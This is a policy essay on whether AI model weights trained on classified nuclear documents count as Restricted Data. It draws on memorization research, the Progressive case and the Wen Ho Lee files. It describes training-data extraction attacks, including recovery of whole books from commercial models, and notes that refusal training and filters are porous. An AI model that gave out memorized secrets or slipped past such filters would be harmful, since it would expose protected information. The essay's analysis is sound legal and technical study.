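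It would be a mistake to aim for no leakage at all, because the exchange is useful only if some information from Sandia's documents reaches Los Alamos through the weights and improves the answers engineers get there. That information might be only a field's vocabulary and habits of thought, which few people would object to sharing, or it might be the contents of particular reports.

### How much language models memorize

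Language models can recite some of their training text, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 by extracting passages from one. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their 2023 study found that recitation increases with the size of the model and with how often a passage is repeated in the training data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar result for 3-billion-weight models trained on excerpts from Project Gutenberg's books. The models memorized an excerpt only after training on it more than a few times, and for ordinary next-word training, further repetitions had a diminishing effect.

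*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on a model that the Chandler team has used. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each stretch and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it is usually very small. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a stretch as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% for each token.

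Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced nearly the whole book. Commercial chatbots can also reproduce memorized books, despite their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

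These results show that a model of this kind can store a long document, but they probably overstate the risk to an ordinary laboratory report. Passages from famous books appear in many places online, so a model may train on the same one hundreds of times. With two passes over the data, Chandler would train on a report twice, unless the archive held several copies.

Experiments with continued pretraining are closer to what the laboratories did. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes one in which researchers further trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on specialized biology exercises. For 1,024 of those exercises, they then gave the model the task and the first eight tokens of the answer. It reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 42.4% of cases.

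Some of that 42.4%, which looks alarming for a weapons archive, may not be memorization. Descriptions of enzymes tend to follow set patterns, and a model that has learned the patterns could complete some descriptions it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking a capable model to repeat a passage. The model will do so whether or not the passage was in its training data, so a high success rate on training data alone doesn't prove memorization. A proper test also needs similar text that the model was not trained on, and the 42.4% covers only training exercises.

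Another experiment found a much smaller effect. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tracked the model DFM Decoder through three stages of training on the same collection of text. One measure of the overlap between its output and that text rose only from 22.8 to 25.4 tokens. These findings differ too much to predict how much Chandler has memorized. That probably depends on how repetitive the documents are and how long the training lasts, and the laboratories would have to measure it.

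### Would the archive fit?

A different approach is to ask how much a model could store at most. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits. (John Morris also led the 2023 work on recovering text from vectors.) They treat a model as having memorized a text to the extent that the model makes the text easier to predict than general knowledge would. If p is the probability that the trained model gives the text and q is the probability from a reference model that knows the subject but not the particular text, the amount memorized is

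log₂(p / q)

or zero if p is smaller than q. Suppose a reference model gives "214" a probability of 0.1% as the number of steps in the Corrin Point lighthouse, and the trained model gives it 90%. The trained model has memorized log₂(900), or about 9.8 bits. By contrast, if both models can do arithmetic, both will give a high probability to the answer to a sum, and the formula will correctly count almost nothing as memorized.

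To find the maximum, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers increased the data, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the figure only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 on average.

At 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model could hold

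8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

or 3.6 gigabytes. The information in 150 million tokens depends on how predictable they are. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If each were equally likely, a token would carry 17 bits, and Sandia's set would hold about 2.6 billion bits. Real text is much more predictable. If the base model typically gives the right token a one-in-eight chance, each token carries 3 bits, and the total is

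150 million × 3 = 450 million bits

or about 56 megabytes. The one-in-eight chance is only an assumption, and technical reports full of numbers and abbreviations may be harder to predict. On these figures the model's capacity is 64 times the information in the documents, and even at 17 bits per token it would be 11 times.

Other experiments give lower estimates of capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per weight using invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different setup. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model would have 14 times the capacity it needs at 3 bits per token.

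Chandler has not necessarily memorized the archive. One reason is that new information has to displace or share space with what the model already holds. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each would be more than 1,500 times the model's capacity.

Storing information also takes repetition. The 2-bit estimate comes from training in which a model was shown each fact 1,000 times, whereas the Chandler team's published runs made two passes through the data. A model can lower its penalty by learning general patterns instead of memorizing. On real text, the small models that Morris and colleagues trained memorized particular examples until they reached capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. Unlike those models, which were trained from scratch, Llama has already learned the patterns of English and of much published science,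 so it may be able to predict a good part of a new report without memorizing any of it.

Capacity is more useful for showing what a model cannot have stored, but even then it gives little reassurance. An adapter, the small removable set of weights, can store much less than the full model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per adapter weight for one model and treats this as a minimum. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million weights could hold 40 million bits, about 9% of the 450 million bits in Sandia's documents. That is still equivalent to some 27,000 pages, and a secret can be as short as a random six-digit number, which takes only about 20 bits.

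The project may nevertheless move to adapters, because Kotevska and colleagues expect exchanging full sets of weights to become impractical for models with trillions of parameters.

### Understanding without memorizing

According to Sandia Lab News, future research will try to ensure that the model does not "memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." This aim is reasonable for much of what a model could learn from an archive. It could learn from thousands of documents what an abbreviation means, how engineers lay out a test report, or which measurements usually go together, without being able to recite any of the documents. Morris and colleagues call this kind of learning generalization.

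The distinction does not hold for other knowledge. A model can't work out from a general understanding of lighthouses that Corrin Point has 214 steps, so it will get the number wrong unless it has stored it. Engineering archives are full of such facts, including test results, dimensions and the reasons someone rejected a material in 1974, and they are often what an engineer wants to know. A version of Chandler that had memorized none of them would be safer but less useful as a replacement for the documents. The laboratories could combine the two methods, using a trained model for familiarity with the field and retrieval for the particular facts the user is allowed to see.

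The aim of preventing replication also fits poorly with secrecy rules, which protect a fact in any wording. Tests for verbatim copying suit copyright disputes, but they would miss a secret that the model had paraphrased. So even preventing all replication would not settle whether the weights are classified.

### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Since repetition encourages memorization, the easiest defense is to remove duplicate text before training. Archives tend to contain many drafts, revised editions and standard forms, so the laboratories could probably remove a lot without much effect on what the model learns.

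But software that finds duplicates looks for matching text, so it would miss forty inspection reports that give the number of steps in forty different sentences. Repetition may also be an unreliable guide to risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on material that included personal details and found that how often a detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether the model would leak it. Even if a laboratory removed every duplicate, its model could still memorize something that appeared once.

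If all three laboratories hold the same report, federated training will train the model on it three times as often, and no laboratory would notice because none can see the others' files. They could compare cryptographic fingerprints of their documents, but two copies that differ by a single comma would have different fingerprints.

Differential privacy is a stronger defense because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose an engineer trains a model with a certain report in the data and then trains it again without the report. Training involves chance, so each attempt could produce many different sets of weights. The training is differentially private if, for any group of possible outcomes S,

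P(outcome in S with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ

and if the same is true with the two cases swapped. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε, the privacy budget, controls the strength of the guarantee. With ε at 0.5, including the report can make an outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from δ, so even someone who examined every weight would learn little about whether the report was there. To achieve this, the training software caps the effect that each record can have on the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide an effect of that size.

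The guarantee applies to a single record, but a weapons laboratory wants to protect a fact, however many records contain it. If forty reports contain the same fact, their combined budget is 40 × 0.5 = 20, and the factor of 1.65 becomes about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. The laboratories could instead treat each site's whole collection as one record. With three sites, however, the noise would have to hide roughly a third of everything the model had learned, which would be hard to do without ruining the model.

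Sources disagree about how much differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy. The Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed stable under this kind of noise in tests on one of the department's largest supercomputers. Kotevska and colleagues are more cautious, though Kotevska also led that work. They warn that the noise can materially reduce a model's usefulness and that researchers have tested the improved methods only in controlled settings. They also want privacy budgets "reported plainly". This matters because a system with a large enough ε needs hardly any noise, so its accuracy will look excellent even though its privacy guarantee means almost nothing. Carlson's account of Chandler does not mention differential privacy.

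Whatever defenses the laboratories choose, they could test the result with fairly little effort. Before training, they could set aside a random tenth of the documents. Afterwards, they could ask the model to complete passages and answer questions from both the training documents and the ones set aside. If it did much better on the training documents, the difference would directly measure how much it had memorized, including facts it could restate in new words. The test could still miss a rare secret that nobody thought to ask about. If it revealed a serious problem, the laboratories could retrain the model without the documents responsible, since training took only hours or days in the published runs. They could also try to remove the knowledge from the finished weights, though this is less certain to work.

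As part of the Genesis Mission, Carlson's team is adapting Chandler's training system for large models that work with partial differential equations, the mathematics behind most physics simulations. These models would probably learn from simulation results instead of reports, and they could memorize the behavior of a particular design, which a search for copied sentences would not find.

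## The Progressive case and whether model weights can be Restricted Data

No court has decided whether model weights can be Restricted Data. The nearest precedent is a 1979 lawsuit in which the government claimed that a journalist without a clearance had put a nuclear secret into a magazine article. A federal judge stopped the magazine from printing the article, but the case ended before a higher court ruled on his decision.

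### Morland's article and the injunction

*The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading public sources and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees. He never had access to classified documents, although someone may have let a classified detail slip in an interview. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret", explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works.

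According to the findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that part of the article was Secret/Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The editors' main defense was that any diligent reader could find the same information. The government answered that some of it had never appeared in print. It added that even published facts could be secret in this form, because the article combined concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another."

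On March 26, Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a trial. The government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning, so Warren found that publication would "likely" break the law and never finally decided whether it would. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not regard it as a set of building instructions ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement").

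In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the most important difference between that case and the Progressive case was that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing Restricted Data. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would be a serious but reversible error, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a thermonuclear war.

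The case is best known for the idea that combining public facts can create a secret, but Warren's ruling relied on that idea less than the government's argument did. He found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, so another judge could accept all of his reasoning and still rule for a writer who used only published facts. The idea now has firmer support in the Department of Energy's rules. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows classification by "association" when unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. An example would be working out the height of the Corrin Point lamp from the number of steps and the height of each step.

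### The end of the case

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put them in the public domain.

Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent a senator a letter describing what he had deduced from public sources. The department declared the letter classified and got a court order against a student newspaper that planned to print it. Another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on September 16, and the government dropped both cases.

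The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, consists of the single word "DISMISSED". Morland's article came out in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classification, while Zhang and Henderson point out that it is not binding. Both are right in a sense, since a later judge may find the opinion persuasive but need not follow it.

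### What the Atomic Energy Act prohibits

"Born secret" refers to the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which applies no matter who the author is. On a literal reading, a student who works out a weapons secret alone has created Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a bomb on paper in 1976. They say the government classified his work.

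Creating Restricted Data is not in itself one of the Act's communication offenses. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets out separate offenses for passing it on and for acquiring it:

| Offense | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data with a hostile purpose | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
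| Communicating it without that purpose | Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used to do either of those things | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring it | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Disclosing it to an unauthorized person | Current and former government staff, contractors and licensees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

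The offenses of communicating and acquiring cover any document, plan, model, instrument or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". In 1954 "model" presumably meant a physical model, but the rest of the list is broad enough to include a weights file.

Under another section of the U.S. Code, if the department judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it before it happens. This power would matter most for open weights, which anyone can download, because a company cannot recall them after release. Warren's comparison of reversible and irreversible mistakes would apply fairly strongly to such a release.

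For an AI company, the most important words in the table are probably "reason to believe". Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren treated this requirement as met once the government showed that the information was harmful. If other judges did the same, a company would have little defense after its model disclosed a weapons secret. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might help people make nuclear weapons, and prosecutors could use those warnings as evidence.

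The case doesn't fully support that reading. Before the government sued, officials had told the editors, by telephone and in person, that publication would help other countries. Those warnings gave the editors a reason to believe it would, which a company might not have. The Act also requires reason to believe that the data "will" be used to cause harm or help a foreign nation, but Warren wrote mostly about what the article "could" do. A company that had received a specific warning about its model would be in much the same position as the editors, but one that had only published general concerns would have a better defense.

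### A model trained on classified documents

Suppose a laboratory trains a model further on Secret/Restricted Data reports. Because the laboratory works for the government, nobody can argue that the information is private, but it is an open question whether the weights contain or reveal any of it.

The format of a model's weight file does not prevent it from being Restricted Data. The department's rule defines information as facts or knowledge, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained", and its definition of matter covers data in any physical form. A scanned blueprint is also a file of numbers that nobody can read without software. If the model can give a classified dimension when asked, the file reveals that dimension.

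It is harder to decide what to do with a model that has not disclosed anything so far. The rule requires a derivative classifier to review anything that "potentially contains" Restricted Data. Until the review is done, staff must protect it at the highest level and category it might contain. Classifiers work from guides, which list which facts are classified, or from marked source documents. If no guide covers the case, it goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report any new decision. Until then, staff must protect the model as at least Secret/Restricted Data.

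Significant doubt therefore prevents the director from classifying a new fact, but doubt about whether a file contains a known secret keeps access to the file restricted. With weights, that doubt might never go away, because testing can prove that a model contains a secret but can hardly prove that it doesn't. Models memorize only some of their training text, so a model trained on classified nuclear data might contain nothing classified, and the laboratory might still be unable to show this.

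Even a model trained only on a laboratory's unclassified reports could become classified, because the rule allows classification by "compilation" as well as by association, much as Obama's order does. A compilation can't be marked portion by portion, so the whole file would be classified. That suits ordinary trained weights, in which a fact has no particular location. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to nuclear information would be classified. This might work for an adapter, which is a separate file, but probably not for a model whose weights have all changed.

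Sending the trained weights back to the company that supplied the base model could be a crime even if everyone involved meant well, because the disclosure offense for insiders in the U.S. Code does not require intent to cause harm. A laboratory employee would only need to know, or have reason to believe, that the file held Restricted Data and that the engineers receiving it were not authorized to receive it.

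### A commercial model that works out a secret

Suppose a company trains a model only on public material, and the model works out something the laboratories keep secret. This is the situation most like Morland's. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that the law would treat the output as a communication of Restricted Data, even though every source was public.

Classification is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" implies, because the department's rule leaves the decision on privately generated information to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. The department must publish a notice of any such decision, though the notice can omit the details. If the company's model arrived at a fact that the laboratories classified decades ago, the department could argue that the fact was already Restricted Data and needed no new decision. The company could reply that the rule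 requires a written decision on information "privately generated" in the United States, with no exception for facts the government already knows. Both readings seem reasonable, and the case against *The Progressive* doesn't settle the matter, because it predates the rule. This paragraph describes the 2018 version of the rule. eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, the online edition, notes changes to this part of the regulations shortly before July 9, 2026.

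The weights might not be Restricted Data even if the answer is. A model might have learned the number of steps at Corrin Point and the height of each from public sources, and multiply them only when a user asks how high the lamp is. Until then, the weights contain two public facts and the ability to do arithmetic. If that made the weights Restricted Data, a physicist's education might be Restricted Data too. The department presumes that basic physics and mathematics are unclassified, which also counts against treating a general ability as secret. But if the company later trained the model on its own answers, the height itself could end up in the weights.

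Warren's opinion could help either side where it stresses that Morland needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to ask the right questions. A chatbot's user may supply some of that skill, and so may have done as much as the company to produce the secret. An AI agent that searches the web and runs calculations for hours needs much less from the user. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover such systems, because it is unclear when the synthesis of public information becomes classified. With an agent, the secret might exist only in its notes, and deleting them could remove it.

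Cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret doctrine. The government has instead relied on narrower tools, such as export controls and secrecy orders on patent applications.

### A model that holds a secret but will not state it

A company might discover that its model can output a weapons secret, and then block that output. It could train the model to refuse, which usually leaves the information in the weights, or run a separate filter on questions and answers.

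Zhang and Henderson argue that the legal result depends on who controls the weights. If a company releases them openly, filtering is extremely difficult because people run the model on their own computers. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from such weights, the weights may be born secret as soon as training puts it there. With a closed model, users see only what the company lets through. If the company can reliably block the secrets, perhaps only the outputs, not the model, would be secret.

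This is convincing as an account of what counts as communication. A company that publishes a model's weights has arguably communicated the secret, even if nobody has yet asked the model a question that would reveal it. The company has not told anyone the secret if it keeps the weights private and blocks the answer.

It is less convincing on whether the weights are classified. Under the department's definition, a file is classified if it contains a secret, just as a document in a safe is still classified. If the weights contain a secret, a filter does not remove it, and a thief could copy the weights without the filter. So a closed model could be classified even if the company had committed no communication offense. If the model had worked out the information by itself, classification might first require a written decision by the Secretary.

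Such a decision would presumably force the company to move the weights to approved facilities and limit access to people with clearances, which would be hard to combine with a public service. Officials therefore have a practical reason to prefer Zhang and Henderson's reading for commercial models. They have no such reason for a nuclear-trained model inside a laboratory, where the facilities and cleared staff are already in place. A filter could still help enforce need-to-know among that model's users, but it would not make the weights unclassified.

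Filters also fail. Zhang and Henderson call safeguards added after training "fairly porous", and a user who gets past one receives the secret in plain text. If a company had measured how often this happened, its test results might be used to show that it had reason to believe a disclosure would occur. That could discourage companies from testing, which the department should want them to do.

### Objections to treating weights as secret

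One objection is that weights are not statements. Every reader of Morland's article got the same information, but a model's answer depends on the question and may be wrong. Suppose the correct number of steps is 214, and a model gives that number in one answer out of ten and other numbers in the rest. Someone who doesn't already know the number can't tell which answer is right. A random number generator would also produce 214 occasionally, but nobody would consider the generator classified for that reason.

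This shows that the law needs a threshold, though it does not show that weights can never reveal a secret. The threshold could be based on how much more likely the model is to give the right answer than a similar model that never had access to the secret, which is essentially how Morris and colleagues measured memorization. No public rule sets such a threshold.

The objection could also backfire on the companies. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a company that persuaded a judge that weights convey nothing might escape the classification rules but lose its best constitutional defense against an injunction. The paper also concludes that restricting the open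 release of models would be a prior restraint, so in its view the government would still face constitutional limits.

The born-secret doctrine might be unconstitutional when the government applies it to private work. Warren held that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad, but only as applied to that article, and the appeals court never reviewed his decision. A company with a large legal budget might be more willing to challenge the doctrine in court than a small magazine was. The government might prefer to avoid such a case, since it could lose a power that is useful as a threat.

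The most serious practical problem with a broad reading is the number of models it would cover. Under the department's rule, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, and published literature may contain information that is still classified. Developers train ordinary models on large amounts of public text. If some of that text is still Restricted Data, then under a broad reading any model that has memorized it contains Restricted Data, even though the developer did nothing unusual. For example, Morland's article has been in print since 1979. A model that could recite the whole article would contain Restricted Data unless the department has since declassified everything in it that officials objected to.

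Developers would have trouble finding out whether this had happened. They don't know what is secret, and the rule forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that something in the open literature is classified or accurate. The rule exists for a good reason. In 1979, scientists at Argonne complained that the government's sworn statements had in effect publicly confirmed that Morland's account was largely correct. A request to remove a particular answer from a model could confirm a secret in the same way. But without some confidential way to ask, a company can comply with a broad reading of the law only by luck.

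Zhang and Henderson want the department to set thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to explain how developers should test for them. They note that informal talks with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that policy might do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon.

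### The department's AI policy

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in December 2025 and had a minor revision in January 2026, doesn't specify whether the weights of a model trained on classified data are classified. It directs staff to follow the existing rules for any data used to train a model, written into a prompt or produced as output. Anyone unsure whether information is classified must ask a classification expert before entering it. Controls on who may use or fine-tune a model must match the sensitivity of the data involved, which suggests that a model trained on classified data needs the same protection as the data. The policy excludes AI used for basic or applied research or as a component of a national security system, and these exclusions probably cover most of the models relevant here.

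No public guidance from the department appears to settle the status of weights trained on Restricted Data. Unpublished guidance may exist, because the department gives its classification guides only to people who need them, even when the guides are unclassified. The laboratories have also spent decades handling the computer codes that simulate nuclear weapons, which, like weights, are files that can produce secrets when someone runs them.

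## How weapons physics codes and their output are classified

A weapons physics code is a program that simulates how a nuclear weapon behaves. ("Code" here just means software and has nothing to do with encryption.) The laboratories can classify each part of such a program separately:

- the source code, which contains the physics equations and the methods for solving them;
- the data tables, which list measured properties of materials;
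- the input file, or "input deck", which describes the object to simulate;
- the output, which is the numbers the program calculates.

Suppose the lighthouse authority has a program that works out how far away a ship can see the Corrin Point lamp. Its source code contains a textbook formula:

d = 3.57 √h

Here h is the lamp's height in meters and d is the distance in kilometers. The constant 3.57, which depends on the earth's radius, serves as the data table. The formula and the constant are both public. The input file contains the height, which the authority keeps secret. For a height of 38.5 meters, the output is 22.2 kilometers. Anyone who sees that output can calculate (22.2 / 3.57)², which is about 38.7, and so learn the secret height to within 20 centimeters. A public program with a secret input can therefore produce a secret output. Real simulations are much harder to reverse, but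 many programs print a copy of the input above the results, so an attacker who has the output doesn't need to reverse them.

### Why some codes are public

Los Alamos distributes one of its best-known physics codes, MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle), to users around the world. MCNP simulates neutrons and other particles passing through matter. It follows one particle at a time, using random numbers to determine how far the particle travels and what happens when it meets an atom, and repeats this until the averages settle. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021), staff created MCNP in 1977 by combining several of the laboratory's specialized codes, and released it for public distribution in 1983. A center at Oak Ridge now issues about 1,250 new licenses a year.

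MCNP is still subject to export controls. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code*, US citizens may request the source code, but others should generally ask for a version they can run but not read, to avoid delays. The Oak Ridge center, RSICC, keeps records so that the government can monitor the use of American nuclear technology. The controls can also tighten after release. According to an archived Los Alamos notice, an export control office made the laboratory remove the user manual from public websites in November 2001.

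MCNP and a weapons design code differ mainly in what they reveal. The Department of Energy presumes that basic physics and the properties of plutonium and uranium at ordinary temperature and pressure are unclassified. It presumes that material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if they are mainly useful for weapons. Two tables about the same metal can therefore have different classifications. If a laboratory used MCNP to study a classified weapon, the input file and any revealing output would be classified, but the program would be the same one that universities use.

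A design code's source can be secret even if every equation in it is in a textbook. Stephen Younger, who ran the weapons program at Los Alamos, told a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2000 that no computer could handle all the complexities of a nuclear explosion, so programmers had to choose what to simplify. Knowing which simplifications are good enough was one of the most sensitive parts of weapons design, he said, and experienced physicists could waste a great deal of time finding out for themselves. American designers had also used measurements from nuclear tests to calibrate their codes.

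### Protect as Restricted Data

Output gets harder to classify as its volume grows. Suppose the lighthouse authority simulates the air in the lamp room at 10,000 points and 1,000 moments, and prints the temperature, pressure and air speed each time. That makes 30 million numbers, or 60,000 pages at 500 numbers a page. At two minutes a page, a reviewer would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to check the printout, and the engineer might have another one ready the next morning.

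The weapons laboratories had this problem for decades and addressed it with a handling label, "Protect as Restricted Data" (PARD). *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000), a New York Times article, quotes a 1995 Los Alamos manual that reserved PARD for high-volume output with a "low density of potentially classified data." The label, which was not a classification level, let staff use a printout without first finding out which of its numbers, if any, were secret.

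PARD still required substantial protection. Under a manual that the Department of Energy (1999) issued that August, only people with a Q clearance and a need-to-know could see PARD printouts, and only inside restricted areas. Every page had to carry the PARD label. Anyone sending a printout to another site had to get it reviewed first, and managers had to check periodically that printouts were not piling up. But the storage rules were looser than for Secret documents. Staff could keep printouts in a room that they controlled during the day and locked at night, so scientists could leave them on their desks overnight, as Broad reports. Scientists also did not have to record what they destroyed.

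The PARD category let scientists work at the speed of their computers, but it relied on the secrets being thinly spread to protect them. A secret dimension does the same harm whether it is alone on a page or among 30 million harmless numbers. Robert Henson, a former weapons designer at Los Alamos, told Broad that sheets of his PARD paper had once blown out of an open window. He thought the category contradicted itself by aiming for both high secrecy and relative openness. The department eventually agreed that it was risky and ordered the laboratories to stop using it by June 30, 2002.

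The 1999 manual also limited PARD to paper. Staff had to treat the same numbers as Secret Restricted Data while they were on a computer. But in the 1990s Los Alamos had also applied PARD to computer files, as level five on a nine-level security scale. This became important when the government prosecuted a scientist for copying some of those files.

### The files Wen Ho Lee copied

Wen Ho Lee was a mechanical engineer in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons. *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), by the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, gives the government's account of what he did. In 1993 and 1994 he moved 19 collections of files from the secure part of the laboratory's computer system to the open part, then copied them to portable tapes on a colleague's machine. In 1997 he made another tape directly from the secure system. The files included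 source codes, data files and input decks for weapons, some of them among the most modern.

The laboratory let files move from the secure part to the open part because scientists often ran unclassified work on the secure computers, which were more powerful, and brought the results back. The system relied on each file's label, and users could set the label themselves. Lee saved classified files with a command that declared them unclassified, which allowed him to move them.

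The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the total at more than 800 megabytes, equivalent to over 400,000 pages. Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000), which drew on court documents, gives at least 806 megabytes. Reno and Freeh counted ten tapes with classified data, seven of them missing, while Route Fifty counted 15, with nine missing. The plea agreement also refers to seven missing tapes. Lee said he had destroyed them, but during the plea negotiations he revealed that he had made copies, so Reno and Freeh thought 14 or more tapes might be unaccounted for.

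Investigators discovered the copying while pursuing a suspicion, never proved, that Lee had given China information about the W-88 warhead. He lost his job on March 8, 1999, and a search of his office around that time turned up a list of the files. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts. He spent the next nine months in jail without bail, mostly in solitary confinement.

The indictment described the files as secret or confidential Restricted Data. But Lee's lawyers found a 47-page Los Alamos analysis in the prosecution's evidence showing that every file had been either unclassified or PARD when he copied it. Officials had raised the markings only after he was fired. His lead lawyer, Mark Holscher, called the indictment "deceptive". Officials replied that they had examined the files and found highly sensitive material in them.

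Both sides agreed that the files contained nuclear secrets, and the rules prohibited putting even PARD data on an unsecured computer. The old marking therefore probably mattered most as evidence of Lee's state of mind. His employer had ranked the files five out of nine, which made it harder to argue that he meant to steal the country's greatest secrets.

### What the tapes were worth

At Lee's bail hearing in December 1999, Younger testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. John Richter, a retired weapons scientist who still worked at the laboratory part-time, disagreed the following August. Newspapers quoted him as saying that 99 percent of what Lee had copied was unclassified.

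Richter later told the Senate that he had meant only the source codes. Richter (2000), in *Opening Statement*, called these "only slightly classified" because some of their physics dates to the 17th century. He considered the materials data classified, and the input decks "truly classified" because they described actual weapons. But he compared an input deck to part of a recipe, which is little use without a kitchen, the ingredients and a skilled cook. The tapes gave basic dimensions but lacked the drawings, specifications and manufacturing instructions, which take up about a foot of shelf space. He thought the harm from losing the tapes was marginal at worst.

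Younger stood by his testimony at the same hearing. He agreed with a colleague who had called the files the "crown jewels" of the American arsenal, and said they could help a non-nuclear state to design a crude but effective nuclear weapon without testing it. The senators asked why such important files were classified only as Secret, a level that allowed staff to send them by mail. He answered that Secret Restricted Data had seemed high enough, because access to it also required a Q clearance.

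The two experts disagreed more about what another country would do with the contents of the tapes than about the contents themselves. Richter accepted that the designs and the test data were not in the open literature. His 99 percent figure is also compatible with Younger's view of the codes, because the sensitive simplifications in a 100,000-line program could all be in the 1,000 lines that are not textbook physics. A percentage of lines measures the density of sensitive material, as PARD did, but is a poor guide to its value.

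Neither expert is likely to have read everything. Younger had worked from detailed listings of the files and information about their contents. Reno and Freeh complained that the defense's experts had not reviewed the tapes, although Richter told the Senate he had seen one of the input files.

On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the government agreed to drop the other 58. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted to keeping a tape with a file related to national defense outside the secure area. The court sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Judge James Parker said the executive branch had led him astray and, as ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported, apologized for the "unfair manner" of Lee's detention.

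The FBI found no direct evidence that Lee had given the files to a foreign government. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer, told the Senate that every discussion of Lee's motive had come down to his ethnicity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report rejected the claim of ethnic profiling and said officials had been right to call the secrets extremely sensitive, but it found the harsh conditions of Lee's detention troubling.

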